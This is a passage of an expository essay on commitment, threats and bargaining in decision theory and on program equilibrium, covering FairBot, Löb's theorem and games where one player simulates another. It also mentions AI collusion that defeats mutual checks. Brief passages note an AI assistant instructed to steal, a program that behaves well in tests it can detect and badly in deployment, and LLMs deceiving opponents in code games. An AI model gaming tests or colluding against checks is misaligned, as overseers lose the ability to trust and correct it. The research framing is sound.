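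People find it hard to hold a response constant, though software can do it easily. But a constant response protects an agent from pressure only if it leaves a threatener with nothing to gain. A program that always pays blackmailers is just as unresponsive as one that never pays, but it makes blackmail profitable. Similarly, a player in the demand game who always asks for $1 of the $10 is as unresponsive as one who always asks for $5, but leaves the other player free to take $9.

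Whether others can foresee a program's response to a threat depends on how they predict it. A blackmailer who knows only the program's incentives will expect it to pay whenever paying would leave it better off than being attacked. Even a blackmailer who can read the program's code has to read it before he commits himself to attack.

The fourth premise assumes that the threatener is responsive, and he may not be. If the researcher with the virus attacks every program regardless of what he expects it to do, no program can influence him, and each does better by paying. So the argument shows how an unresponsive agent can do well against responsive ones, but it doesn't show which of two agents will be unresponsive.

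### A human who asks for $9

Vladimir Slepnev described a game in 2011 in which the weaker agent is the unresponsive one. In Soares and Fallenstein's account, a human plays the demand game against a program that follows updateless decision theory and can simulate him completely. He doesn't know how the program works, but he has heard that it predicts very well. He writes down 9, reasoning that the program will predict this and write down 1, which it does.

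The program reaches this answer by going through the possible outcomes from best to worst and looking for a policy that provably leads to each one. In the virus example, the best outcome is to lose nothing. The program can prove that refusing leads to it, because the researcher predicts the program's choice by running its reasoning. Against the human, the program looks for a way to get $10, then $9, and so on. By simulating him, it can prove that he writes 9, so the best outcome it can find is the $1 it gets by writing 1.

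Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that greater predictive power can harm an agent. This is a version of the paradox of omniscience, but here the agent harmed is a program designed to resist exploitation. It refuses a blackmailer who can simulate it but gives in to a human who can't.

Theorists disagree about whether the program makes a mistake. On one view, the problem simply stipulates that the human writes 9, so he is like any other fixed feature of the world, and no one could get more than $1 from him. On another view, he writes 9 because he expects programs like this one to give way, and he would have written something else if he knew they would refuse. The second view seems right if his belief reflects how such programs behave. The program's search for proofs misses this connection because it treats his 9 as fixed once the program has simulated him.

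The human doesn't need a perfect predictor. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* analyzes a smaller game with $3 to divide, which commenters said is closer to Chicken than to the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the program foresees his choice with probability *p*, asking for $2 earns him 2*p* dollars on average, while asking for $1 earns him $1 for certain, so he should ask for $2 if the program is right more than half the time. In the $10 game, suppose the program asks for $1 when it foresees a demand of $9 and for $5 when it fails to. Asking for $9 then earns him 9*p* dollars on average, which exceeds the $5 he could get safely if *p* is above 5/9 (about 56 percent).

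### When the stronger reasoner does worse

A similar difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem when the agent reasons better than the predictor. In Gary Drescher's version, "agent simulates predictor", the predictor has only a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, but the agent can simulate the predictor in full.

The agent runs the simulation and learns whether the opaque box contains $1,000,000. Either way, taking both boxes now brings $1,000 more than taking one, so it takes both. The predictor can work out from general principles that the agent will do this, so it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent with the same theory that couldn't run the simulation would have taken one box and found $1,000,000 in it.

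Updatelessness doesn't help here as it did with the transparent boxes. An updateless agent sets aside what it has observed but not what it has calculated, and it learns the prediction by calculation. If it also set that result aside, as it does with money it can see, it would leave the $1,000 and the box would be full. But it is hard to say in general which conclusions an agent should set aside, since it needs some of them to make any choice.

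More reasoning power doesn't always hurt an agent. In one formal model, the agent's axioms are strong enough to show that the predictor's proofs are reliable. The agent can then prove that the opaque box is full if and only if the agent takes only that box, so it does and gets the million. If the predictor has the stronger axioms and the agent has only more computing time, the agent can calculate the prediction but can't prove that it had to be correct, so it takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty.

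### A rock marked $9

King's post *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* replaces Slepnev's human with a rock that has "$9" painted on it. LDT is logical decision theory, a family of theories that includes FDT and updateless decision theory. An LDT agent does best against the rock by asking for $1, which leaves the rock with $9. A second LDT agent in the rock's place could expect at most $5, because two agents who reason identically can't both average more than half. If we judge decision theories by how much their followers get, the rock does better than LDT in this game.

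King then extends the argument to every possible agent. Demands must be whole dollars, and at least $1. For any agent X, there are two cases:

- If X always asks for $1 against the rock, take the game of playing against X. The rock gets $9 in that game, while X averages at most $5 against its own copy.
- If X sometimes asks for more than $1 against the rock, take the game of playing against the rock. X averages less than $1 there, while an agent that always asks for $1 gets $1.

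So for every agent there is some game in which another agent would have done better in its place. Some commenters found this result familiar, since for any program one can imagine an environment that predicts its output and punishes it. King replied that the example more specifically counters the common assumption that an LDT agent could never regret its theory, because it could always act as a more successful agent would. An LDT opponent can give way to a natural rock but refuse an agent that has turned itself into one, because it knows that agent had a choice.

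One reply is that the game is unfair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because the payoff depends on how the player came to ask for $9 and not only on the asking. King answers that a theory meant for many agents has to cope with games between two of its own followers, and those games would also be unfair if playing against an LDT agent is unfair. King's proof rules out a theory that does best against every opponent, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to imitate the rock, since imitators don't get $9. Another commenter similarly compares the rock to a winning lottery ticket, because a win doesn't show that buying the ticket was wise.

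Others question whether the rock is a player, since it gains nothing from $9. If a person put it there and collects the money, that person is the opponent, and placing the rock was his move. An agent can refuse to reward that move, just as it can refuse blackmail. If nobody put the rock there, asking for $1 is like harvesting a field that yields less grain than one would like, and rejecting the $1 as unfair would only leave the agent with nothing.

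People in experiments seem to make the same distinction. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the second person refuses, both get nothing. People often refuse an offer of $2 out of $10, but Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher reported in 2003 that people are much more willing to accept a low offer if they know the proposer could not have made a better one.

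An agent that gives way only to natural rocks must be able to tell them from manufactured ones, and anyone who makes a rock has a reason to hide its origin. A company could sell a bargaining program that always asks for 90 percent and describe this as an accident of its training. People can be tempted to make a rock even when they don't mean to deceive anyone. *Lucky Omega Problem* describes a game in which a programmer's agent has several arguments for cooperating, although the programmer would do better to send a simple program that always defects.

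### What happens when stubbornness spreads

A stubborn demand can also arise by chance and spread because it succeeds. Nobody designed it, so an agent that gives way to natural rocks would give way to it. Suppose people meet in pairs to divide $10, and some always demand $9 while the rest are responsive. Responsive people split the money evenly with each other and ask for $1 when they meet a fixed demander, while two fixed demanders who meet get nothing.

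If *x* is the share of fixed demanders, a fixed demander averages 9(1 − *x*) dollars and a responsive person averages 5(1 − *x*) + *x*. When fixed demanders are rare, they get nearly $9 and everyone else gets nearly $5, so more people become fixed demanders. The two averages are equal when *x* is 0.8. At that point, 64 percent of meetings end with nothing for either side, and everyone averages $1.80. Each responsive person was right to take $1 rather than nothing, but because they all did, fixed demanding spread and their average fell this low.

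People who stubbornly demand half can prevent this. Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, studied populations of "obstinate" agents, whose demands never change, and "sophisticated" ones, who adapt to the demand they expect. When everyone knows how much there is to divide, evolution favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and the outcome is an even split. In *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, Dawid and Dermietzel (2004) show that the condition for this outcome to survive small disturbances is that more than half the population always demands half and everyone else is responsive. A newcomer who demands the whole $10 gets it from responsive people and gets nothing from those who insist on $5, so he averages less than $5 only if the second group is the majority.

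This protection can weaken over time. As long as everyone splits evenly, responsive people do exactly as well as those who insist on half, so nothing keeps that group in the majority. Whenever a few people demand $9, responsive people do slightly better, because they collect $1 while those who insist on half get nothing, and they still benefit from the others' refusal to accept less.

Dawid and Dermietzel simulated 100 agents over 50,000 rounds. The agents copied successful strategies and occasionally switched to a random one. When only fixed demands were available, nearly all agents soon demanded half and kept doing so. When the responsive strategy was also available, the population repeatedly went through periods of disagreement and moved far from the even split. How often this happened depended on details such as how frequently agents changed strategy, so the simulations don't show how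 stable an even split would be among real people.

Uncertainty about the amount also weakens the case for a fixed demand. Two people who each insist on $5 get nothing if there turns out to be only $8. Ellingsen found that when the amount is uncertain enough, adaptable agents survive alongside the greedy, obstinate ones they attract, and some bargaining fails.

### Preferences that others can see

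These models assume that people can recognise a stubborn person. Economists have studied the same question for preferences in general. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed what became known as the indirect evolutionary approach, in which people act on their preferences, but material payoffs determine which preferences spread. A visible temper can spread this way if it deters thieves, as in Frank's example of the briefcase.

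Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, compared populations in which people can see each other's preferences with populations in which they can't. A stable outcome must be efficient when preferences are visible, but when they are hidden it must be a Nash equilibrium, which may be inefficient. A hidden preference still affects what its owner does, but others can't change their behavior in anticipation of it.

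The population in which 80 percent demand $9 is very inefficient, so it could not last if every preference were possible and visible. Suppose a newcomer demands $9 from everyone except others of her own type, with whom she splits evenly. She does as well as a fixed demander against the existing population and gets $5 instead of nothing from her own type, so her type spreads. She does better than the fixed demanders because she responds to whether other people are like her.

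In most real cases, people can see each other's preferences only in part. Dekel and colleagues found that even a small chance of seeing the other person's preferences perfectly can destabilize an equilibrium that would be stable if they were hidden. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo 2017) shows that this depends on how much a person learns when she receives a signal. If the signal is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium (one in which any change of strategy makes a player worse off) remains stable, however often people receive it. Someone who wants to benefit from being stubborn therefore needs to give others good evidence of it, at least sometimes.

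### Refusing some of the time

A responsive agent can give way some of the time. Suppose that when the other player demands $9, she accepts the remaining $1 with probability *q* and otherwise asks for more, so that both get nothing. The demander then averages 9*q* dollars, which is less than the $5 he would get by asking for half if *q* is below 5/9. Comments under King's post credit Eliezer Yudkowsky with this kind of solution and argue that it answers the $9 rock in practice. If a programmer builds a rock because rocks seem to win, the rock averages slightly less than $5.

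The same rule works when his demand exceeds $5 by a smaller amount. For each demand, the table gives the acceptance rate at which he gains nothing by asking for more than $5, and her average payoff at that rate. To make him prefer an even split, she has to accept slightly less often.

| He demands | Left for her | Acceptance rate | Her average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $4 | 83% | $3.33 |
| $7 | $3 | 71% | $2.14 |
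| $8 | $2 | 63% | $1.25 |
| $9 | $1 | 56% | $0.56 |

Refusing every demand above $5 would deter him too, but it would lose much more money than the gradual rule when people honestly disagree about what is fair. If he believes that he deserves $5.50, a flat refusal leaves both with nothing, whereas under the gradual rule she accepts about 91 percent of the time.

If all responsive people follow this rule with *q* at 0.55, fixed demanders of $9 earn less on average than responsive people, however common the demanders are, and die out. But if just over 1.2 percent of responsive people always give way, demanding $9 from a randomly chosen responsive person pays more than an even split. If the others accept only 40 percent of the time, this threshold rises to nearly 26 percent, but each meeting with a fixed demander then costs them more.

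Who benefits from a refusal depends on whether demanders can tell people apart. A demander who can foresee what each person will do asks for half from those who would probably refuse and $9 from those who wouldn't, so a policy of refusing protects the person who has it. If he asks everyone for $9, a person who refuses loses $1 and gains nothing in that meeting. Her refusal reduces the number of fixed demanders in the future, but that helps everyone, including people who always give way.

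### What it costs not to respond

Two unresponsive agents can lose everything they are bargaining over, even if neither is greedy. If they are dividing $10 and one always demands $5 while the other always demands $6, they get nothing, though each may have good grounds for thinking its own demand is fair. A responsive agent in place of either would have agreed to a division that gave it at least $4.

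An unresponsive agent may also lose the trust of people who cooperate conditionally. Gauthier's constrained maximisers, for example, defect against an agent that always defects. An agent that always cooperates gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate, since it will cooperate even if she defects. Hiding one's reasoning to avoid pressure has a drawback too. FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, defects against an opponent whose reasoning it can't analyse.

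An agent that ignored every conditional proposal would be safe from extortion but unable to buy anything. An agent therefore needs to ignore threats while still listening to offers and warnings, but the two sides may disagree about the baseline used to tell these apart. Suppose a supplier who has always charged $50 says he will stop deliveries unless the customer pays $60. If the customer regards this as a threat and refuses all threats, they stop trading, even if both would have gained from trading at $60.

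### Choosing not to know

An agent that can't keep its response fixed may be able to avoid learning what it would respond to. Schelling observed that cutting off communication can help in bargaining, since a threat can't influence someone who can't receive it. A person can also make a demand and then become unreachable. A comment under *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that a player who shows her move and leaves the room gets the same result as Slepnev's human. She can't hear any counteroffer, so the other player has to choose among the outcomes her move leaves open.

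Slepnev's program could try to escape the pressure by not simulating the human. If he knows this, he can no longer count on it to ask for $1 after he writes 9. Suppose the program assigns some probability to his writing 9 and the rest to his writing 5. Asking for $1 gets it $1 either way, while asking for $5 gets it $5 if he writes 5 and nothing if he writes 9. It does better to ask for $5 unless it is more than 80 percent sure that he will write 9. Not simulating him therefore doesn't help a program that is already sure that humans always ask for $9.

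The human also has to believe that the program hasn't looked. A program that can secretly simulate people could lie about this, just as a person can lie about not having read a letter. But software may have better ways to prove its ignorance, for instance by showing that the relevant part of its code never runs. It can also discard what it has learned, whereas a person who has heard a threat can't choose to forget it. Conitzer's lecture *Sleeping Beauty and games of imperfect recall* points out that an AI system can forget deliberately, and that poker programs already use imperfect recall.

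An agent can avoid responding to threats by not learning of them, but this only partly protects it. Someone who never opens a blackmailer's letters can't pay him, but the blackmailer may not know that the letters go unread and may carry out his threat. The recipient may also miss offers and warnings in the unopened letters. And a blackmailer who learns that his letters go unread can try another channel, such as writing to a relative.

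### What power adds

A commenter under King's post says that contests like these are about power and "the better predictor wins", but also that the outcome depends on who goes first in the order of reasoning and commitment. These two claims conflict in Slepnev's game. The program is by far the better predictor, but the human's choice comes first in the reasoning, because the program takes his 9 as given while he does not take its 1 as given.

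Power can still help the program by changing the payoffs. Suppose it could make $4 elsewhere if the bargaining failed. It would then refuse the $1 that a demand of $9 leaves, and a human who foresaw this would ask for no more than $6. Or suppose it could fine him $5 afterwards at no cost to itself. Asking for $9 would then leave him $4, less than the $5 he would get by asking for half. If the fine also cost the program something, it would have to make the threat credible in one of the usual ways. Neither power affects a human who has already fixed his demand. He writes 9 anyway, and the program must accept $1 or lose it.

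The ability to inspect others can put the program at a disadvantage, because it makes their commitments visible. A human's private resolve to ask for $9 would have little effect on another human, who couldn't check it, but the program can verify that it is genuine.

The human can't inspect the program in return, so he has to rely on what he has heard about it. In Slepnev's story, he has heard that it predicts people and adapts. If he had heard that such programs demand $5 even when the human demands $9, he would have done better to ask for $5. A powerful agent that wants this reputation has to give people evidence for it, perhaps by building a public record of refusals or by letting others examine its bargaining code. If the evidence reaches the human only after he has settled on $9, and neither side then gives way, both get nothing.

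## Programs that read each other's code before acting

In Slepnev's game, the program can simulate the human, but the human can only guess about the program. In a more symmetric game, two people each send a program to act for them, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. If nobody can alter a program after its owner submits it, its code is a commitment that the other side can read, so neither owner has to build a reputation or throw away a steering wheel to make the commitment credible.

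In what game theorists call a program game, each player submits a program to play an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, on their behalf. Neither player sees the other's program before submitting. Each program then takes the other's code as input and outputs an action, and the players receive the payoffs for those two actions. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

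The simplest cooperative program compares its opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. If both players submit CliqueBot, the programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's CliqueBot defects, and that player can get at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium.

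Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium here even though defecting is dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An action is dominant if it is better for a player whatever fixed action the other takes. But in the program game, an owner who replaces his program also changes what the other program reads, which can change what it does. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, because neither owner could gain by changing only his own.

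### Many equilibria, including bad ones

CliqueBot's method can support many other outcomes. The players pick an outcome and write a program that does its part in that outcome if the opponent's code is identical, and otherwise does whatever hurts the opponent most. A player's punishment payoff is the most he can get when the other program is punishing him. It is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the other program defects, and 0 in the demand game, where it demands the full $10.

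Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any average payoffs the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least his punishment payoff. Game theorists call such results folk theorems. Adam Kalai and three co-authors (2010) proved a similar theorem for commitment devices in general, when each device can depend on the other.

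The theorem covers very lopsided deals as well as mutual cooperation. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma she always cooperates and he defects 60 percent of the time. He averages 3.6 and she averages 1.2. Her average is still more than her punishment payoff, so two programs that carry out this deal and punish any other program are in equilibrium.

Outcomes that are bad for both players can also be equilibria. In the ordinary demand game, two players who each ask for $3 are not in equilibrium, because either could ask for $7 instead. The same demands are an equilibrium if each player submits a program that asks for $3 when the other program is a copy of itself and $10 otherwise.

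Programs can also enforce threats that would fail between people. A shop owner has no reason to start a ruinous price war once a rival has opened. A program written to start one will do so anyway, so the rival does better to submit a program that stays out of the market. But there is also an equilibrium in which the rival's program enters regardless of the owner's code, and the owner's program shares the market.

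Letting programs read each other's code does not determine which player concedes. Suppose two players are dividing $10, and each submits a program that gives its owner $9 and the other player $1 if the other player has submitted the same program, and punishes the other player otherwise. The two programs differ, so each punishes the other's owner and both players get nothing. Either player would have done better by submitting the other's program and taking $1, but neither knew what the other would submit.

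### How two FairBots come to cooperate

Even when the players agree on the deal, CliqueBot defects against a version of itself that has one extra comment in the code or is translated into another programming language. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A better program would base its choice on what its opponent's code does rather than how that code is written.

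FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, which can describe programs once their text is converted to numbers. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it, so no program can cheat it.

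Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Slepnev was the first to prove. This result is less obvious because each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so it seems that neither can go first and that both searches will fail. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. All of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

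His proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that, for any statement P, if the axioms prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", they also prove P itself. This is surprising because the quoted statement looks like a harmless expression of confidence in the axioms. But if the axioms proved it for every P, they would prove every P, including the false ones.

Now let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

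1. If A has a proof, then B is true, and if B has a proof, then A is true. This only describes the code, since each FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, both are true.
3. A proof of the combined statement "A and B" provides a proof of each part.
4. So if "A and B" has a proof, then "A and B" is true.
5. Line 4 is what Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" in the place of P. So "A and B" has a proof, both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

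The proof of Löb's theorem shows why the argument isn't circular, even though it may seem so. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and states "if L has a proof, then P".

1. Suppose L has a proof. Then the axioms prove what L states, which is "if L has a proof, then P".
2. The axioms can also verify the proof of L, so they prove "L has a proof".
3. Together, these give a proof of P.
4. By assumption, if P has a proof, then P is true. So if L has a proof, then P is true.
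5. That is exactly what L states, so lines 1 to 4 are a proof of L.
6. Since L has a proof, line 4 gives P.

At no point does the argument assume that P is true, so neither FairBot has to take the other's cooperation on trust.

FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and with versions that use different axioms if the two sets of axioms have enough in common. It also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so scores 3 when it could have scored 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. It therefore defects against CooperateBot but cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

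PrudentBot's extra check needs stronger axioms than those of Peano arithmetic. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot must rule out FairBot finding a proof that DefectBot cooperates, which it would find if the axioms of Peano arithmetic were inconsistent. Peano arithmetic can't prove that its own axioms are consistent, so PrudentBot adds their consistency as an axiom.

### Searches that have to stop

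A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch limited FairBot to proofs of at most *k* characters. If *k* is very small, two FairBots find no proof and defect. It isn't obvious that a larger *k* helps, because line 2 in the proof of Löb's theorem requires a proof that another proof exists, and that required proof may be longer than *k* characters.

Critch solves this by proving a general statement that covers all large values of *k*. Its proof has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular *k* adds roughly as many characters as *k* has digits, which is only seven for a limit of one million. Once *k* is large enough, the proof fits within the limit, and two FairBots cooperate. They need not have the same code or the same limit. The result covers any two programs that cooperate when they find a proof that the other will cooperate, provided that each searches further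 when its opponent's code is longer and both limits are high enough.

Critch also presents this as a challenge to causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. A causal theorist might say that either would have done better to defect, since what one prints can't affect the other. But no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates, so that outcome was never available. Being foreseen does constrain a program here, but a cooperative program benefits because its opponent reads its code before the program has worked out what to do.

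Critch assumed that the proof system could check proofs efficiently. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) specify a particular proof system and prove the properties they need instead of assuming them. Their whole theory is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it. People still have to judge whether the definitions match the intended concepts.

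Duclaux and colleagues call the limited FairBot DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The opposite program, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The table gives the payoff to the program in each row, using the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from earlier and assuming a high enough limit.

| Payoff to | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against DupocBot | against CupodBot |
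|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **DupocBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **CupodBot** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than DupocBot. Each defects if it can prove that the other will, and the earlier argument from Löb's theorem, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, shows that both can find such a proof.

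The outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot had been an open problem since 2022. Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their proof system, which treats the two actions symmetrically. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof produces another valid proof of the same length. The same exchange turns DupocBot into CupodBot, so when the two meet they must take opposite actions. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because it would need a proof that CupodBot cooperates when CupodBot would in fact be defecting. So for any limit on proof length, DupocBot defects and gets 4, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

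A rule can also behave quite differently from its description. A program called DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". The 2022 paper that posed the open problem stated that DIMCID would cooperate with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a high enough limit, it defects against everyone. If there were a proof that DIMCID defects, then "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect" would be trivially true, because DIMCID wouldn't be cooperating. DIMCID would find a proof of it and defect. So if there is a proof that DIMCID defects, then DIMCID does defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof therefore exists.

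Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. In the other nine, one program has to prove, within its own search limit, that another program's search will fail. Nobody knows whether such proofs are short enough, so it is also unknown whether a PrudentBot with a limited search cooperates with FairBot, or even with itself. Its caution may prevent the cooperation that Barasz and colleagues proved for unlimited searches.

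Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which those with higher payoffs became more common. All 1,000 random starting mixtures led to full cooperation, and DupocBot always survived, usually alongside CooperateBot and a program that imitates how its opponent treats CooperateBot. Those two survive only because no programs that would exploit them remain.

The result depends partly on which programs are available. Duclaux and colleagues added two "trolls", one of which cooperates with everyone except DupocBot. Full cooperation then emerged in 97.5 percent of runs, because DefectBot does well against that troll and DupocBot doesn't. As with King's rock, a program that does well against most opponents can still do badly against one designed to treat it differently.

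### Running the other program instead

Searching through all proofs up to a useful length is far too slow in practice. A program could instead run its opponent's code and copy the action it outputs. This works well against DefectBot, but the program never finishes when it plays a copy of itself, because each copy keeps running the other.

Caspar Oesterheld published a simple remedy in 2019. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. When two of these programs meet, they can start a chain of simulations within simulations, but each run has probability ε of ending the chain. If ε is 0.1, the chain lasts ten runs on average and has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of going past a hundred. The chain always ends with a program that cooperates outright, and each earlier program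 copies the action of the one it simulated, so both programs cooperate in the real game.

ε must be at most two thirds, or a player would do better by submitting DefectBot. DefectBot gets 4 when the other program cooperates outright and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3ε, while cooperating gets 3. At ε = 0.1, DefectBot averages only 1.3. The ε-grounded FairBot is simpler than FairBot but does slightly worse against DefectBot, averaging 0.9 at the same ε where FairBot gets 1.

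Players may choose different robust programs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the ε-grounded FairBot and the proof-based FairBot still cooperate with each other. The ε-grounded FairBot simulates the proof-based FairBot and copies its action. So if the proof-based FairBot finds a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot will cooperate, both cooperate, which is again the condition for Löb's theorem. PrudentBot also cooperates if it tolerates an opponent that occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of these programs.

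This robustness has so far mostly been shown for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation is easy to define. According to Oesterheld, none of these approaches is enough to prove Tennenholtz's folk theorem for games with any number of players. They also don't help two people who disagree about how to divide $10, since FairBot's rule doesn't specify whether demanding $5 or $9 counts as cooperating.

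### When looking costs something

Program games usually let both sides read each other's code for free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other, and has to pay to do so. In its main example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the assistant is honest, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If Bobble has told it to steal, Alice loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. Without a way to check, Alice expects theft and doesn't hand over her savings.

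Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run Bobble in a test that it can't tell from the real thing. If she always ran the test, Bobble would always be honest and she would be wasting her money, but if she never ran it, Bobble would steal. In one equilibrium, Bobble steals 7 percent of the time, while Alice runs the test five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble without testing it. Testing and trusting each bring her $16,250 on average. Bobble averages $25,000 whether it steals or not, since it gets $150,000 from theft only when Alice hasn't run the test.

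If the test were cheaper, Bobble would steal less often, but Alice wouldn't look more often. How often she looks has to balance Bobble's temptation to steal, which doesn't depend on what the test costs her. If the test costs $1,000, Bobble steals 1 percent of the time and Alice averages $23,750. If it costs more than $20,000, Alice gains nothing from it.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar general result for games in which both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the simulated player could openly commit to an action. Apart from some games with ties, cheap enough simulation creates a new equilibrium that is better for both players than any existing one. But the players may not reach it. If Alice thinks the assistant is no more than 28 percent likely to be honest, a $7,000 test isn't worth buying. She walks away without running the test, and Bobble has no reason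 to be honest.

Simulation can also harm both sides. Suppose two partners could earn 100 each from a joint business, and one of them would then protect the profits with a password. Without simulation, the other partner won't try to guess it, because a wrong guess would send her to prison. If she can easily simulate his choice of password, she will take the money. He foresees this and refuses to start the business.

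In other games, the ability to look harms only the player who has it. She chooses the row here and he chooses the column.

| | He plays L | He plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **She plays U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **She plays D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

L is better for him whatever she does, so without simulation he plays L, she plays D, and she gets 2. If he can count on her to simulate him, he plays R, she sees this and plays U, and she gets only 1. This outcome is possible when simulation is free, even though nobody forces her to simulate him. If someone paid her to simulate him, it would be the only equilibrium.

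The same thing happens in Chicken and in simple threat games. When the simulator is certain to simulate the other player, the only equilibrium left is the one that favours the simulated player. A blackmailer therefore gains if his victim always checks whether he is serious, because her checking lets him commit. This is the paradox of omniscience again, except that here the predictor gives up some payoff to predict.

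Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always makes her best response to what she sees. That rules out a simulator who threatens to punish whatever she doesn't like, so their results probably understate how useful simulation could be for extortion. They also assume that the code is genuine and that its owner doesn't change it later, which leaves open whether anyone can inspect real AI systems this reliably.

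### Seeing only part of the code

In practice, an agent may know something about another's program without being able to read it. For instance, it may have tested the program or know that the same company built both of them. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program it is facing, and ask when such partial knowledge makes any difference.

Reading an opponent's code makes no difference if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. Equilibria in which nobody randomises then have the same outcomes as in the original game, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This resembles Bagwell's result on noisy reports, that an agent can influence an observer only if the observer's belief changes with what the agent does. Testing a program has the same weakness, because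 a program that can tell a test from the real situation can behave well in the test and badly in the real situation.

Duclaux and colleagues then used their eight programs to measure how much programs need to know about each other to cooperate. They varied *transparency*, the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a program's information removes, from 0 to 1. Each program also had a level of *caution*. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates only if there is at least an 80 percent chance that its opponent is one it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity. In one version, programs were easy to confuse if they behaved alike, and in another if their code looked alike. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

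| Caution | Programs that behave alike are easy to confuse | Programs with similar code are easy to confuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. When programs that behaved alike were easy to confuse and caution was 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling and cooperated about a fifth of the time.

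More cautious programs needed more information, and programs that required certainty needed to know exactly which opponent they faced. A less cautious program can cooperate more easily but loses FairBot's protection against cheats, since it may mistake its opponent for a friendlier one and cooperate with it.

These figures come from eight small programs and one set of payoffs, so the exact thresholds have little bearing on other cases. They also depend on an unsettled assumption about the pairings. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced cooperation, but some cautious programs also cooperated at certain low levels of transparency and not at the levels in between. Duclaux and colleagues note that cooperation between AI systems is unwelcome when the systems are supposed to check one another, so designers of such checks may want to limit what the systems can learn about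 each other.

### When programs have to learn

The programs described so far were short and written by hand, but language models can write them too. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tested how well models could predict and classify the strategies of such programs, and had the models play two-player matches. The matches produced both cooperative and deceptive behaviour, so letting opponents read the code doesn't stop players from trying to mislead them.

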